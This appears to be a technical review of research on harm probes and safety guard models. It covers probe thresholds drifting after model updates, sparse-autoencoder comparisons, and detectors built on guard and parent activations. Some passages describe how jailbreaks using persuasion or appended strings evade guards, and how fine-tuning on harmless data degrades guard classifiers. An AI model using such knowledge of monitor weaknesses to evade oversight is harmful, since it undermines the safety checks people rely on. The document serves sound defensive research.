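AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but using a probe to flag prompts also requires a threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33, so the probe flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, AUROC stays the same, but the probe now flags 9% of harmless prompts.

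Shire and Kim tested for this in 16 public model updates. They trained each probe on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, using the old model's activations averaged over tokens. They set the threshold to flag 1% of other harmless prompts, then applied probe and threshold unchanged to the new model. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, giving 18 comparisons. These are some of the results, where the second column is the factor by which the rate of false positives changed:

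| Update | False positives | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, pretrained to Instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained to Instruct | × 2.2 | 41.1% to 53.5% | 0.917 to 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both pretrained | × 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
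| OLMo 2 7B, one post-training stage to the next | × 1.05 | 82.9% to 83.7% | 0.986 to 0.986 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor in the table is slightly higher than the ratio of these two rates because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the prompts. Across all 18 comparisons, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by a large amount or ends at a low value, and none of the probes met either criterion.

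Eight of the ten large rises occurred in the first set of nine comparisons, most of which compared a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version. Later updates to instruction-tuned models did less damage, but Shire and Kim also used different data and prompt formats for them, so they do not attribute the difference to the kind of update.

Refitting the probes changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002, so the updates had not destroyed the information. Most of the damage came from changes in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. When Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores to have the new mean and standard deviation, they reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, and in 77.3% of the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than that factor. Adjusting only the mean did so in 73.0% of the 63. Choosing a new threshold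 from harmless prompts run through the updated model brought the false-positive rate back to 1%.

CKA between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, so it gave little indication that the false-positive rate had tripled.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves, on either general instructions or safety data. Across three lengths of training, the safety data disturbed the threshold 5.5 to 5.8 times as much as the general instructions did (on a logarithmic scale). After 25 steps, the safety data had moved the average harmless activation by 51.2 units (standard deviations of each coordinate). The cosine between this shift and the probe's direction was 0.041, barely more than a random direction might give, but the shift was large enough to move the average 2.1 units (51.2 × 0.041) towards the probe's harmful side. General instructions moved the average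 by 28.9 units, almost none of it along the probe's direction. The comparison is only suggestive, with one training run for each, but it shows how an almost perpendicular shift can still disturb a threshold.

None of these updates was guard training. If a probe from Llama 3.1 8B flagged far more text in Llama Guard 3, the guard might be more sensitive to harm, or guard training might only have shifted all the scores. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts would distinguish the two. Rerunning the parent model also gives a useful baseline. When Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two types of processor, the activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3%.

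### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only the properties that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and researchers label latents by inspecting the text that activates them. The versions trained for Google's Gemma 3 models compute

z = JumpReLU((h − b)W + c) and ĥ = zD + b.

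The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation h, multiplies the result by the matrix W and adds a second offset, c. JumpReLU then keeps each entry that exceeds its own learned threshold and sets the others to zero. The surviving entries, z, measure how strongly each latent is active. The decoder adds up the corresponding rows of D to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many latents at once.

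Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used these SAEs to look for changes that raw activations might hide. The starting model was Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already instruction-tuned. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of separate copies on four tasks: logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples each, while tool calling had only 50 and 13. At layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26, Chopra compared activations before and after training, then encoded both sets with SAEs trained on the original model and compared the latents. With a dictionary of 262,144 latents, the average cosines were:

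| Task | Layer 7: raw, latent | Layer 13: raw, latent | Layer 22: raw, latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996, 0.874 | 0.992, 0.830 | 0.960, 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996, 0.894 | 0.993, 0.909 | 0.968, 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998, 0.898 | 0.996, 0.883 | 0.980, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, 0.949 | 0.995, 0.957 | 0.976, 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations hide substantial changes in meaning. The pattern was similar for all three dictionary sizes. But safety training did not stand out by this measure, since its latent cosine at layer 22 was almost the same as for mathematics.

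### Why raw and latent cosines differ

Part of the gap could come from the offset that the encoder subtracts. For example, the vectors (10, 0) and (10, 2) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting a shared offset of (9.5, 0) leaves (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2), whose cosine is 0.24. The vectors differ by (0, 2) in both cases, but this difference lowers the cosine more when the first coordinate is small.

As a rough estimate, suppose the activations have equal lengths and the offset is at right angles to everything else. For safety training at layer 22, removing the offset would by itself lower the cosine from 0.980 to 0.707 if the offset made up 93% of the squared length. At layer 7, it would have to make up 98% to account for Chopra's figures. Chopra does not report the offset's size, but subtracting b from the raw activations and recomputing their cosine would show whether it explains the drop. If the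 result were close to 0.7, the change would still be real and the raw cosine would have understated it, but a simple subtraction would have revealed it just as well as the SAE.

Thresholds could widen the gap further. Suppose three latents each have a threshold of 1 and a value of 1.05 before it is applied. If fine-tuning lowers one of them to 0.95, the cosine between the old and new values is 0.999 before thresholding but 0.82 after, because that latent drops to zero. Comparing the values before and after JumpReLU would show how much of Chopra's result comes from small changes that move latents across their thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) gives some reason to think these changes contribute. It compared SAEs trained from different random seeds and found that keeping only the latents active in the target SAE lost much of what otherwise carried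 over between them.

The dictionary is also fitted only to the base model. Chopra argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in its latents reflects a genuine shift in the representation. A change in the latents does show that the activations changed, but its size depends on the dictionary. An SAE may encode unfamiliar activations poorly, spreading a new direction over many old latents or leaving it out of the reconstruction. Comparing the SAE's reconstruction errors on the two models would help detect this, as would training a second SAE on the fine-tuned model and passing both models' activations through it.

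Matching the latents of two separately trained SAEs would be a poor substitute, because the latents can differ even when the underlying model is the same. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tried to reproduce one SAE's map of influences between latents using that of another SAE that differed only in its random seed. Replacing each latent with a single latent from the other SAE gave a score of 0.246 out of 1, and replacing it with a combination of up to 32 gave 0.568. Crosscoders avoid the matching problem by learning one dictionary from both models.

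Chopra did not run the most informative control, which would be a random change of the same size. For each token, this would involve measuring how far fine-tuning moved the activation, moving the original activation the same distance in a random direction, and encoding the result with the SAE. If the latent cosine again came out near 0.7, any change of that size would have a similar effect on the latents. If it stayed near 0.95, fine-tuning would have moved the activations in directions to which the latents are especially sensitive.

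The table offers some evidence that the size of the raw change does not fully explain the change in the latents. At layer 22, tool calling had a slightly lower raw cosine than safety training (0.976 against 0.980) but a much higher latent cosine (0.873 against 0.707). However, each task used its own test texts, and tool calling had only 13, so the difference could also come from the texts.

### Which latents changed

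Chopra also tried to identify the latents behind the change. For layers 7 and 22, Chopra subtracted the average shift in activations caused by fine-tuning and found the main directions of the remaining shifts. Chopra then pushed the original activations along each direction, counted the latents that switched on or off, and flagged the directions with unusually many switches. A language model sorted the descriptions of these directions' ten most frequently switched latents into seven categories.

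For safety training, this gave 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The other tasks had as many or more at layer 22 as at layer 7, so Chopra concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network. The evidence for this early effect is weak. Each flagged direction contributes exactly ten latents, so the finding rests on three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Directions are flagged for standing out from others at the same layer, so the count does not measure how much that layer changed. By latent cosine, safety training changed layer 7 slightly less than mathematics or logical inference did, and changed layer 22 far more than layer 7.

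Chopra also finds that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. At layer 22, latents for computer code made up four of the ten switched by training on logical inference and five of the twenty switched by training on mathematics. These proportions would be surprising only if code made up a much smaller share of the whole dictionary, and Chopra doesn't report that share. The category shares also depend on the dictionary's size. For tool calling at layer 22, the share of latents labelled as unrelated or highly specific fell from 42.5% with the smallest dictionary to 12% with the largest.

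Removing the average shift in representations could also hide one of the main effects of guard training. In Shire and Kim's experiments, a shift in the average accounted for much of the damage to frozen probes.

### Format in place of content

The format of a text, as well as its content, can affect all these measures. The risk is greatest for probes, because researchers often take each class of examples from a different dataset.

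*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem using three kinds of reasoning. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 250 deductive questions, 250 inductive questions and 250 abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation. Each kind came from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe trained to name the benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels were equivalent. The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four, but the probe remained nearly perfect when the abductive questions were left out. Differences in vocabulary or subject matter could have been enough to tell the benchmarks apart.

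Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever the benchmark, the number of options and the response length could predict about the activations. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation, which goes too far. Because benchmark and reasoning type coincide, removing everything associated with the benchmark also removes any real difference between the types, so the fall to chance is largely a result of the design. They acknowledge that the procedure may have removed real signal, and they left a milder version, without the benchmark labels, to future work. The experiment still shows that 100% accuracy on such data cannot establish that a model represents kinds of reasoning.

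A probe for harm has the same weakness if its harmful prompts come from a collection of jailbreaks and its harmless ones from ordinary chats. It might learn to detect length or role-play instead of harm. A classifier that uses only the text gives a useful baseline, because only performance above it suggests that a probe has found more than surface wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that a classifier based on short strings of characters reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, which pairs safe prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones, and 0.640 on another set, which mixes toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming.

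Comparisons between two checkpoints can also be confounded if each model gets its own prompt template. In one of Shire and Kim's updates, the pretrained OLMo 2 received plain text and its fine-tuned successor a chat template. The frozen probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts about ten times as often after the update, and they could not tell whether the template or the new weights were responsible. A guard and its parent should therefore both receive the guard's full template, with harmful and harmless examples matched in source, length and wording. Because the parent may not have been trained on that template, a second comparison should give both models plain text to show whether the difference between them depends on the template.

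## What has been measured inside guard models

Most published studies measure either a guard model or its parent, and far fewer run the same internal measurement on both. Researchers have trained many probes and harm detectors on models without guard training, and these give some idea of what a parent already distinguishes.

### Probes on models without guard training

*LLM Guardrails Probing*, an unreviewed release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains logistic regression probes for several Gemma and Qwen models. Its developers trained a probe on each layer using safe and unsafe texts from Aegis 2.0, a labelled safety dataset. They chose the best layer by cross-validation and tested that layer's probe on the dataset's test set. The scores below are PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score about the same as the proportion of unsafe texts in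 the test set.

| Model | Stage | Best layer | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | pretrained only | 14 | 0.932 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 3 4B | pretrained only | 34 | 0.935 | 0.715 |
| Gemma 3 4B | instruction-tuned | 16 | 0.928 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3 4B, first entry | pretrained only | 36 | 0.920 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3 4B, second entry | pretrained only | 26 | 0.930 | 0.851 |

The English scores are all within 0.015 of each other, so a linear probe can recover much of the distinction from models that have only been pretrained. Instruction tuning made no visible difference in English, but that comparison is uncertain because the release gives the pretrained checkpoint's name for the Gemma model it labels as instruction-tuned.

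The last column shows how the same English-trained probes scored on a Russian version of the test set. Probes on layers 34 and 36 did much worse in Russian than probes on layers 14, 16 and 26. The two Qwen entries use the same checkpoint and have nearly equal scores in English, but their Russian scores differ by 0.105. A guard and its parent could likewise score equally on one test set while representing harm in ways that generalise differently.

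The release also includes probes on Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B, but presents their results as charts. The Qwen probes in the table are also not an exact baseline for the guard, because they use the pretrained Qwen3 4B, while the guard was fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned version.

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) probed smaller models, including the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, the base model for Llama Guard 3 1B. For each layer, they found the direction that best separates safe from unsafe prompts relative to the spread within each class. They then trained a linear classifier on the best layer with 500 examples. The classifier on Llama 3.2 1B reached an F1 of 0.775 to 0.990 on a benchmark of policy violations in fields such as finance, law and social media, with the lowest scores on social media.

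Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each field, so this does not establish that the model has one general direction for harm, despite the title. Much of the separation also seems to need little language ability, since BERT-base, an older and much smaller model, scored 0.697 to 0.947 on the same benchmark.

### Detectors that read a general model

Some researchers have built complete detectors, not just single probes, from a general model's activations. If such a detector performs as well as a dedicated guard, the general model already holds most of the information the guard needs.

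Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a detector called MLPM. At each layer, MLPM takes the output h of the feed-forward step at the prompt's last token and measures its distance from the average output for safe prompts and from the average for harmful ones. If μ is one of these averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, the distance is

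d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

This measure gives less weight to differences along directions in which the outputs vary a lot. Both classes share Σ, so the boundary between them is flat, as in a linear probe. For each layer, MLPM turns the two distances into a probability of harm. It then adds up these probabilities using learned weights, most of which training pushes to zero. The general model's own weights stay frozen.

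On the last layer of an instruction-tuned Llama 8B, the average F1 was 77.2 with ordinary distance and 86.3 with the formula above, which accounts for the covariance. The harm signal in these activations is therefore easy to read only after downweighting the high-variance directions. These directions also dominate CKA, so CKA could miss a change in the harm signal.

MLPM can be compared closely with WildGuard because Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained it on WildGuardMix, WildGuard's own training data. On eight sets of prompts, MLPM on Mistral 7B Instruct had an average F1 of 87.6, against 88.9 for WildGuard, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. WildGuard's largest leads were 3.8 points on ToxicChat and 3.5 on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests. MLPM led by 0.8 points on XSTest. Fine-tuning the whole network therefore improved prompt classification only slightly over a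 simple readout of a similar frozen model. The comparison is not exact, because WildGuard started from the pretrained Mistral 7B rather than the Instruct version and also learned to judge responses and refusals.

On other models, MLPM's average score ranged from 86.0 with Qwen3 8B to 90.2 with OLMo 2 7B, both instruction-tuned. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B scored 85.6, Llama Guard 3 scored 79.6 and ShieldGemma 9B scored 73.1. These three guards had different training data and policies, so their lower scores are weaker evidence about their internals.

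Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained MLPM on pretrained-only versions of four models. These did well on WildGuardMix, but their scores fell more on the other benchmarks than those of the instruction-tuned versions. Results from checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B also suggest that instruction tuning helps. Average F1 rose from 54% after one billion tokens of pretraining to 72% after 40 billion, then gained only about 6 points over the next five trillion. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, added about 10 more points.

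The parent model's training stage could therefore affect how much guard training has to change. Llama Guard 3 8B started from a pretrained-only model, so its guard training may have had to make some of the changes that instruction tuning made in OLMo 2. Qwen3Guard-Gen's parent probably had those changes already. Running MLPM on both guards and both parents would test this.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a paired comparison in *LLM Safety From Within*. They built a detector, SIREN, on four of the models that Meta and the Qwen Team turned into guards. SIREN averages each layer's activations over all tokens and trains a linear probe on the averages, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. It keeps the neurons with the largest probe weights, gives more influence to layers whose probes did well, and feeds the result into a small neural network. SIREN trains about 14 million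 parameters on a parent model with 4 billion. The figures below are F1 scores averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Parent | SIREN on the parent | Guard made from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN had an important advantage. Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, so it could learn each benchmark's definition of harmful content, while the guards applied their own policies. Even so, both Qwen guards beat it on ToxicChat and on WildGuard's test set. But SIREN beat Llama Guard 3 8B by an average of 11.2 points on a benchmark of reasoning traces that it had not been trained on.

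SIREN's average varies by only 1.1 points across parent models. If the parent's representation of harm limited SIREN's performance, the 8-billion-parameter parent would probably have a clearer lead over the 0.6-billion-parameter one. The training labels may matter more than the parent. SIREN's final network is also nonlinear, so it may compute combinations of features that the parent never computes.

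Fine-tuned classifiers did better in a more closely matched test. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on the activations of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct as it wrote responses. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with LoRA to classify responses, using text from the same source dataset. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982 and the fine-tuned 7B model 0.995, meaning that the probe ranked 1.8% of harmful-harmless pairs wrongly and the fine-tuned model 0.5%. Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B scored 0.996, although Guan and colleagues did not train it on that dataset.

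The fine-tuned small model therefore outperformed the probes on a large one. Fine-tuning may have taught the small model to combine features that a probe on one layer can't. Probing the 7B model before and after fine-tuning would show whether information about harm had also become easier to extract.

### When the wording changes

Probe scores can be inflated if the test texts resemble the training texts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) introduced Latent Guard, which compares a chat model's activations with its average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The test prompts had already got past the chat model's own defences. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Latent Guard correctly classified 65.0% of jailbreaks based on persuasion, against 6.8% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 did better on jailbreaks that append a string of characters to the prompt (99.2% against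 91.0%).

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reimplemented Latent Guard on 15 instruction-tuned models and got the opposite result. The test used 2,248 reworded requests that looked more or less harmful than they were, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with violent-sounding words. Latent Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 for every model. It also did worse than a classifier that only counts words and word pairs.

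Linear probes did better. On test texts similar to the training texts, every activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded requests, a probe trained on 2,000 examples per class fell to 0.809. The same type of classifier scored 0.794 when given only a sentence embedding (a general-purpose numerical summary of the text), and a small neural network given the same embedding scored 0.811. Llama Guard 3 also scored 0.811. A probe that is almost perfect on familiar texts may therefore use little information that a good sentence embedding lacks.

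The activations had one clear advantage, on harmful requests wrapped in persuasion. There, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the matching sentence-embedding classifier, and it was higher for all 15 models. Llama Guard 3 did better than the probe at a strict threshold. When each detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the chat model refused, Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5% of the harmful ones and the probe caught 31.5%. None of the 15 models was the one Llama Guard 3 was fine-tuned from, so the test cannot show whether guard training produced this advantage.

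Mishra and colleagues read these activations at the end of the user's instruction. Activations just before the reply were much more closely related to whether each model refused. A probe at that later position in an instruction-tuned parent could therefore be detecting that the model is about to refuse rather than that the request is harmful. A guard does not need to prepare a refusal, so the probe might fail on the guard even if the guard had kept its parent's information about harm.

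### The same detector on a guard and its parent

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same type of detector on Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B and Qwen3 8B. They aimed to flag unsafe text as a model writes it, but the comparison also gives rare paired evidence about a guard's internals.

The detector encodes the activation at each token with a sparse autoencoder. For every latent j, Fang and colleagues recorded its highest value in each text and calculated

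s = (mean in unsafe texts − mean in safe texts) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

The detector uses the latents with the highest scores, typically 32. For each token, it multiplies each latent's value by that latent's score, adds up the products and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. Labelled texts determine which latents it uses and their scores, but the underlying model's weights don't change.

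Fang and colleagues tested three layers on three benchmarks. F1 was roughly 20 points higher on average at layer 18 than at layer 9, and about the same at layer 27 as at layer 18. On Qwen3 8B, the guard's parent model, F1 was between 80 and 85 at the middle and late layers. In the main experiment on Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, the detector scored 82.9 on responses from Aegis 2.0, 81.2 on BeaverTails and 88.8 on SafeRLHF. The detector's scores on the parent were therefore close to its scores on the guard for at least two of the three benchmarks.

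At layer 9, the F1 score is about 20 points below the range of 80 to 85, which could be no better than flagging every text. If a share p of the texts is unsafe, flagging everything gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2p / (1 + p), or about 67 on a 100-point scale when p = 0.5. In both models, this type of detector seems to find usable information about harm only after the early layers.

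That result is consistent with the guard reusing its parent's features, but it does not rule out large internal changes. The detector can use different latents for each model, so similar scores do not mean that the models share latents. Comparing the two lists of 32 latents would be an easy way to check. Three layers also show only roughly where the information first appears.

The prompt format is a more serious problem. Fang and colleagues put each text into a plain template that marks the user's words but leaves out the guard's instructions and policy, so the experiment would not have shown any change in how Qwen3Guard compares a text with the policy.

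It is also unclear which model the sparse autoencoder was trained on. Fang and colleagues describe their method as reusing one trained on the general model, but they mention training one on the guard in their experimental set-up. If they reused the general model's autoencoder, good results on the guard would mean that it still captures information about harm after guard training. If they trained a new one on the guard, the results would show only that a new autoencoder can find such information, much as a refitted probe does.

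Fang and colleagues argue that a guard's activations contain more information than its verdicts show, because their detector often outscores the guard it runs on. For responses, this conclusion depends heavily on SafeRLHF, where the detector scored 88.8 and the guard's own verdicts scored 63.2. On Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, the verdicts scored 2.2 and 3.6 points higher than the detector.

The guard's low score on SafeRLHF is doubtful. For the smaller Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B, Fang and colleagues report an F1 of 63.7, whereas Jiao and colleagues report 89.2 for their 4B version of Qwen3Guard. Jiao and colleagues averaged F1 over both classes, while Fang and colleagues used only the unsafe class, which could explain some of the gap. They may also have used different parts of the dataset or treated Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the SafeRLHF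 result is weak evidence that the guard fails to use information it encodes.

### Fine-tuning a guard again

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, measured the internals of three guard models before and after further fine-tuning. They did not compare the guards with the models they were trained from, but they explain their results with a claim about what guard training does to representations.

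They fine-tuned Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers. Training used rank-8 LoRA for three passes over the data, or about 190 steps. They then recorded activations for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. In the table, class separation is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, divided by the sum of the typical spreads within the two classes. All internal measures are from the last layer.

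| Measure | Granite Guardian | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85% to 0% | 5% to 15% | 35% to 5% |
| Outputs scored as ambiguous | 15% to 100% | 90% to 75% | 65% to 90% |
| CKA with the original guard | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cosine with the original guard | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Distance between class averages | 12.19 to 0.00 | 12.34 to 9.97 | 11.03 to 7.94 |
| Class separation | 0.68 to 0.00 | 0.62 to 0.47 | 0.97 to 1.01 |

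Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data can destroy a guard model's internal boundary between harmful and harmless text. They describe a complete collapse in Granite Guardian and partial degradation in Llama Guard 3. In WildGuard, refusals fell even though the separation between harmful and harmless text rose slightly, so they suggest that the fine-tuning disrupted a later decision step.

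WildGuard's figures are consistent with that explanation. The distance between its class averages fell by 28%, and the spread within the classes, calculated by dividing distance by separation, fell by about 31%. The activations moved closer together overall, but the two classes remained as distinct as before. However, Hossain and colleagues elsewhere give WildGuard separation scores of 0.118 and 0.153 and distances of 37.1 and 62.7, which do not match the table.

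The refusal rates are hard to interpret because these models are classifiers. Hossain and colleagues gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and looked for keywords in its output. They counted an output as a refusal if it explicitly declined, as compliance if it provided harmful content, and as ambiguous otherwise. Llama Guard 3 could therefore correctly answer "unsafe" and be counted as ambiguous, which may be why 90% of its outputs were before the extra training.

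Granite Guardian's high initial rate may come from its parent, the only instruction-tuned parent of the three. The parent's tendency to refuse could persist through guard training and reappear when the input lacks the guard's usual template. If so, the fall from 85% to 0% would reflect the loss of behavior inherited from the parent's chat training. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the proper template would show whether the guard could still classify.

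Each of the 20 prompts accounts for 5 percentage points, so Llama Guard 3's apparent improvement from 5% to 15% is a change from one refusal to three. The 80 prompts used for the internal measures contain only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 different harmless ones, with the rest repeated. The harmless prompts are all factual queries, so the separation between the two classes may partly reflect the difference between asking for a fact and asking for instructions.

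Hossain and colleagues also report that harmful outputs from WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 judged these outputs, so the figure apparently measures harmful text WildGuard wrote when used as a chat model. It is weak evidence of how many harmful prompts WildGuard would fail to flag.

### Could the zeros be a numerical fault?

After the extra training, four of Granite Guardian's internal measures were 0.00, but its activations had moved by an average of 48.64 within a set of 32 directions computed from the original guard, which Hossain and colleagues call the safety subspace.

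One would expect this combination if the fine-tuned model's recorded activations were all zero vectors. The class averages, the distance between them, and the class separation would then all be zero. Code that avoids division by zero would typically return 0 for the cosine and CKA. The movement would be finite, equal to the size of the original activations within the safety subspace. This could happen if the computation overflowed and a later step replaced invalid values with zeros.

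Ordinary forgetting would probably leave a CKA above zero. If two unrelated sets of activations each vary equally along k directions, the standard formula gives a CKA of roughly k / (k + n) for n prompts. With k = 10 and the 64 prompts that Hossain and colleagues used for CKA, this is about 0.14. Repeated prompts would raise it, because each model gives a prompt and its copy the same activations.

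A real collapse remains possible. If the model gave every prompt the same nonzero activation, the distance, class separation and CKA would also be zero. The average cosine would be zero only if that activation were at right angles to the original ones. The model would also predict the same first word for every reply, so it would have failed to learn the Alpaca task too. Its loss on Alpaca and the lengths of its activations would help distinguish a collapse from a fault.

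Hossain and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by adding a penalty for changes within the safety subspace. With the penalty, Granite Guardian kept a refusal rate of 75% and a CKA of 0.98. If the unprotected model suffered a numerical fault, this result may show only that the protected model avoided it. Hossain and colleagues also computed the penalty on the same safety prompts they used for the internal measures, so the high CKA may not extend to new prompts.

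### The specialization hypothesis

Hossain and colleagues propose the "specialization hypothesis" to explain Granite Guardian's result. It holds that guard training concentrates safety information in a few directions. This would make classification efficient but brittle, because a small change to those directions could badly impair it. If the hypothesis were true, guard training would change internal representations even if the parent model already held all the necessary information.

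Hossain and colleagues' main evidence is that Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell by 85 percentage points, whereas other researchers found drops of up to about 55 points in chat models. But the two results come from different models and different experiments. Hossain and colleagues did not apply their fine-tuning to Granite Guardian's parent model, which is the comparison needed to test the hypothesis.

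They also report that 77% of the movement in Granite Guardian's activations was within the safety subspace. Most of that subspace has no special connection to the boundary between harmful and harmless text. They built it by combining the differences among prompts of the same class with an amplified copy of the difference between the two classes, then keeping the 32 strongest directions. One of these should lie close to the difference between the classes, but the others mainly describe variation within a class, such as the difference between a prompt about fraud and one about weapons.

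The other two guards do not clearly support the hypothesis either. The share of movement within the safety subspace was 65% for WildGuard and 51% for Llama Guard 3, but class separation remained in WildGuard and fell in Llama Guard 3. A direct test would first compare Granite Guardian with its parent before any further training. Researchers could remove the directions most useful for detecting harm from each model's activations, one at a time, and refit a probe after each removal. If the guard's probe failed after far fewer removals than the parent's, guard training would have concentrated the information about harm.

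### Information that a verdict may not use

Probes and detectors show that a model's activations contain certain information, but they don't show that the model uses it. A correct verdict can even require a guard to ignore that information. For example, if Llama Guard's policy leaves out violence, the correct verdict on a violent threat is "safe", even though a probe might still detect the threat in the activations.

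A guard may also fail to use relevant information in its activations. *LLM Guardrails Probing* includes probes designed to detect this by sorting activations into correct alarms, false alarms, correct passes and missed violations. If a probe can reliably distinguish missed violations from correct passes, the activations contain some information that could have corrected the verdict. That information may be only a surface property of the texts the guard tends to miss, so the probe would need testing on texts with matched wording.

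The layers that work best for a detector are not necessarily the ones a guard uses to compute its verdict. MLPM gave most weight to the middle layers of Mistral 7B and the final layers of OLMo 2 7B. Those weights show which layers were useful for MLPM's own classification. If a guard computes its verdict from an earlier copy of the same information, removing the signal from the layers MLPM weighted most might not change that verdict.

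In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test such dependence for one misleading cue. They found that suppressing a small set of attention heads and neurons made guards much less sensitive to the cue while largely preserving their normal accuracy.

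## Measuring a change in attributions

Suppressing attention heads and neurons, as Feng and colleagues did, shows whether a guard's verdict depends on them. Attribution methods estimate this dependence for every input token or internal component at once, so a researcher can run them on a guard and its parent and compare the results.

Token attributions treat the model as a single function from text to score and show which words raise or lower the score. Component attributions show which attention heads, feed-forward steps or connections carry that effect. If a guard and its parent both rely on the word "kill" but pass its effect through different heads, only the component attributions will differ.

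### Integrated gradients

The simplest token attribution is gradient times input. It multiplies each number in a token's input vector by the slope of the score with respect to that number, then adds up the results.

Attributions based on the gradient at a single input can be misleading. Suppose a guard gives a text the score 2·c·p, where c measures violent content and p is 1 if the policy forbids violence. When both are 1, the score is 2, but gradient times input attributes 2 to each factor, for a total of 4. The gradient can also be close to zero. If the score is the probability of "unsafe" and the "unsafe" logit exceeds the "safe" logit by 8, the probability is 0.9997 and its gradient with respect to the logit difference is only 0.0003, so every token looks unimportant.

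Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, averages the slope along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, an input chosen to represent missing information, to the actual input x. For the i-th number in the input, the attribution is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where F is the score and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at a number of points. In the example, with a baseline of c = p = 0, the slope for c at each point is 2α, which averages 1. Each factor therefore gets 1, and the two add up to the score.

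The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the score is −3 for the baseline and 4 for the real message, the attributions must sum to 7, and a total well short of 7 means that the software used too few points. Completeness doesn't determine how the method divides the total among the tokens.

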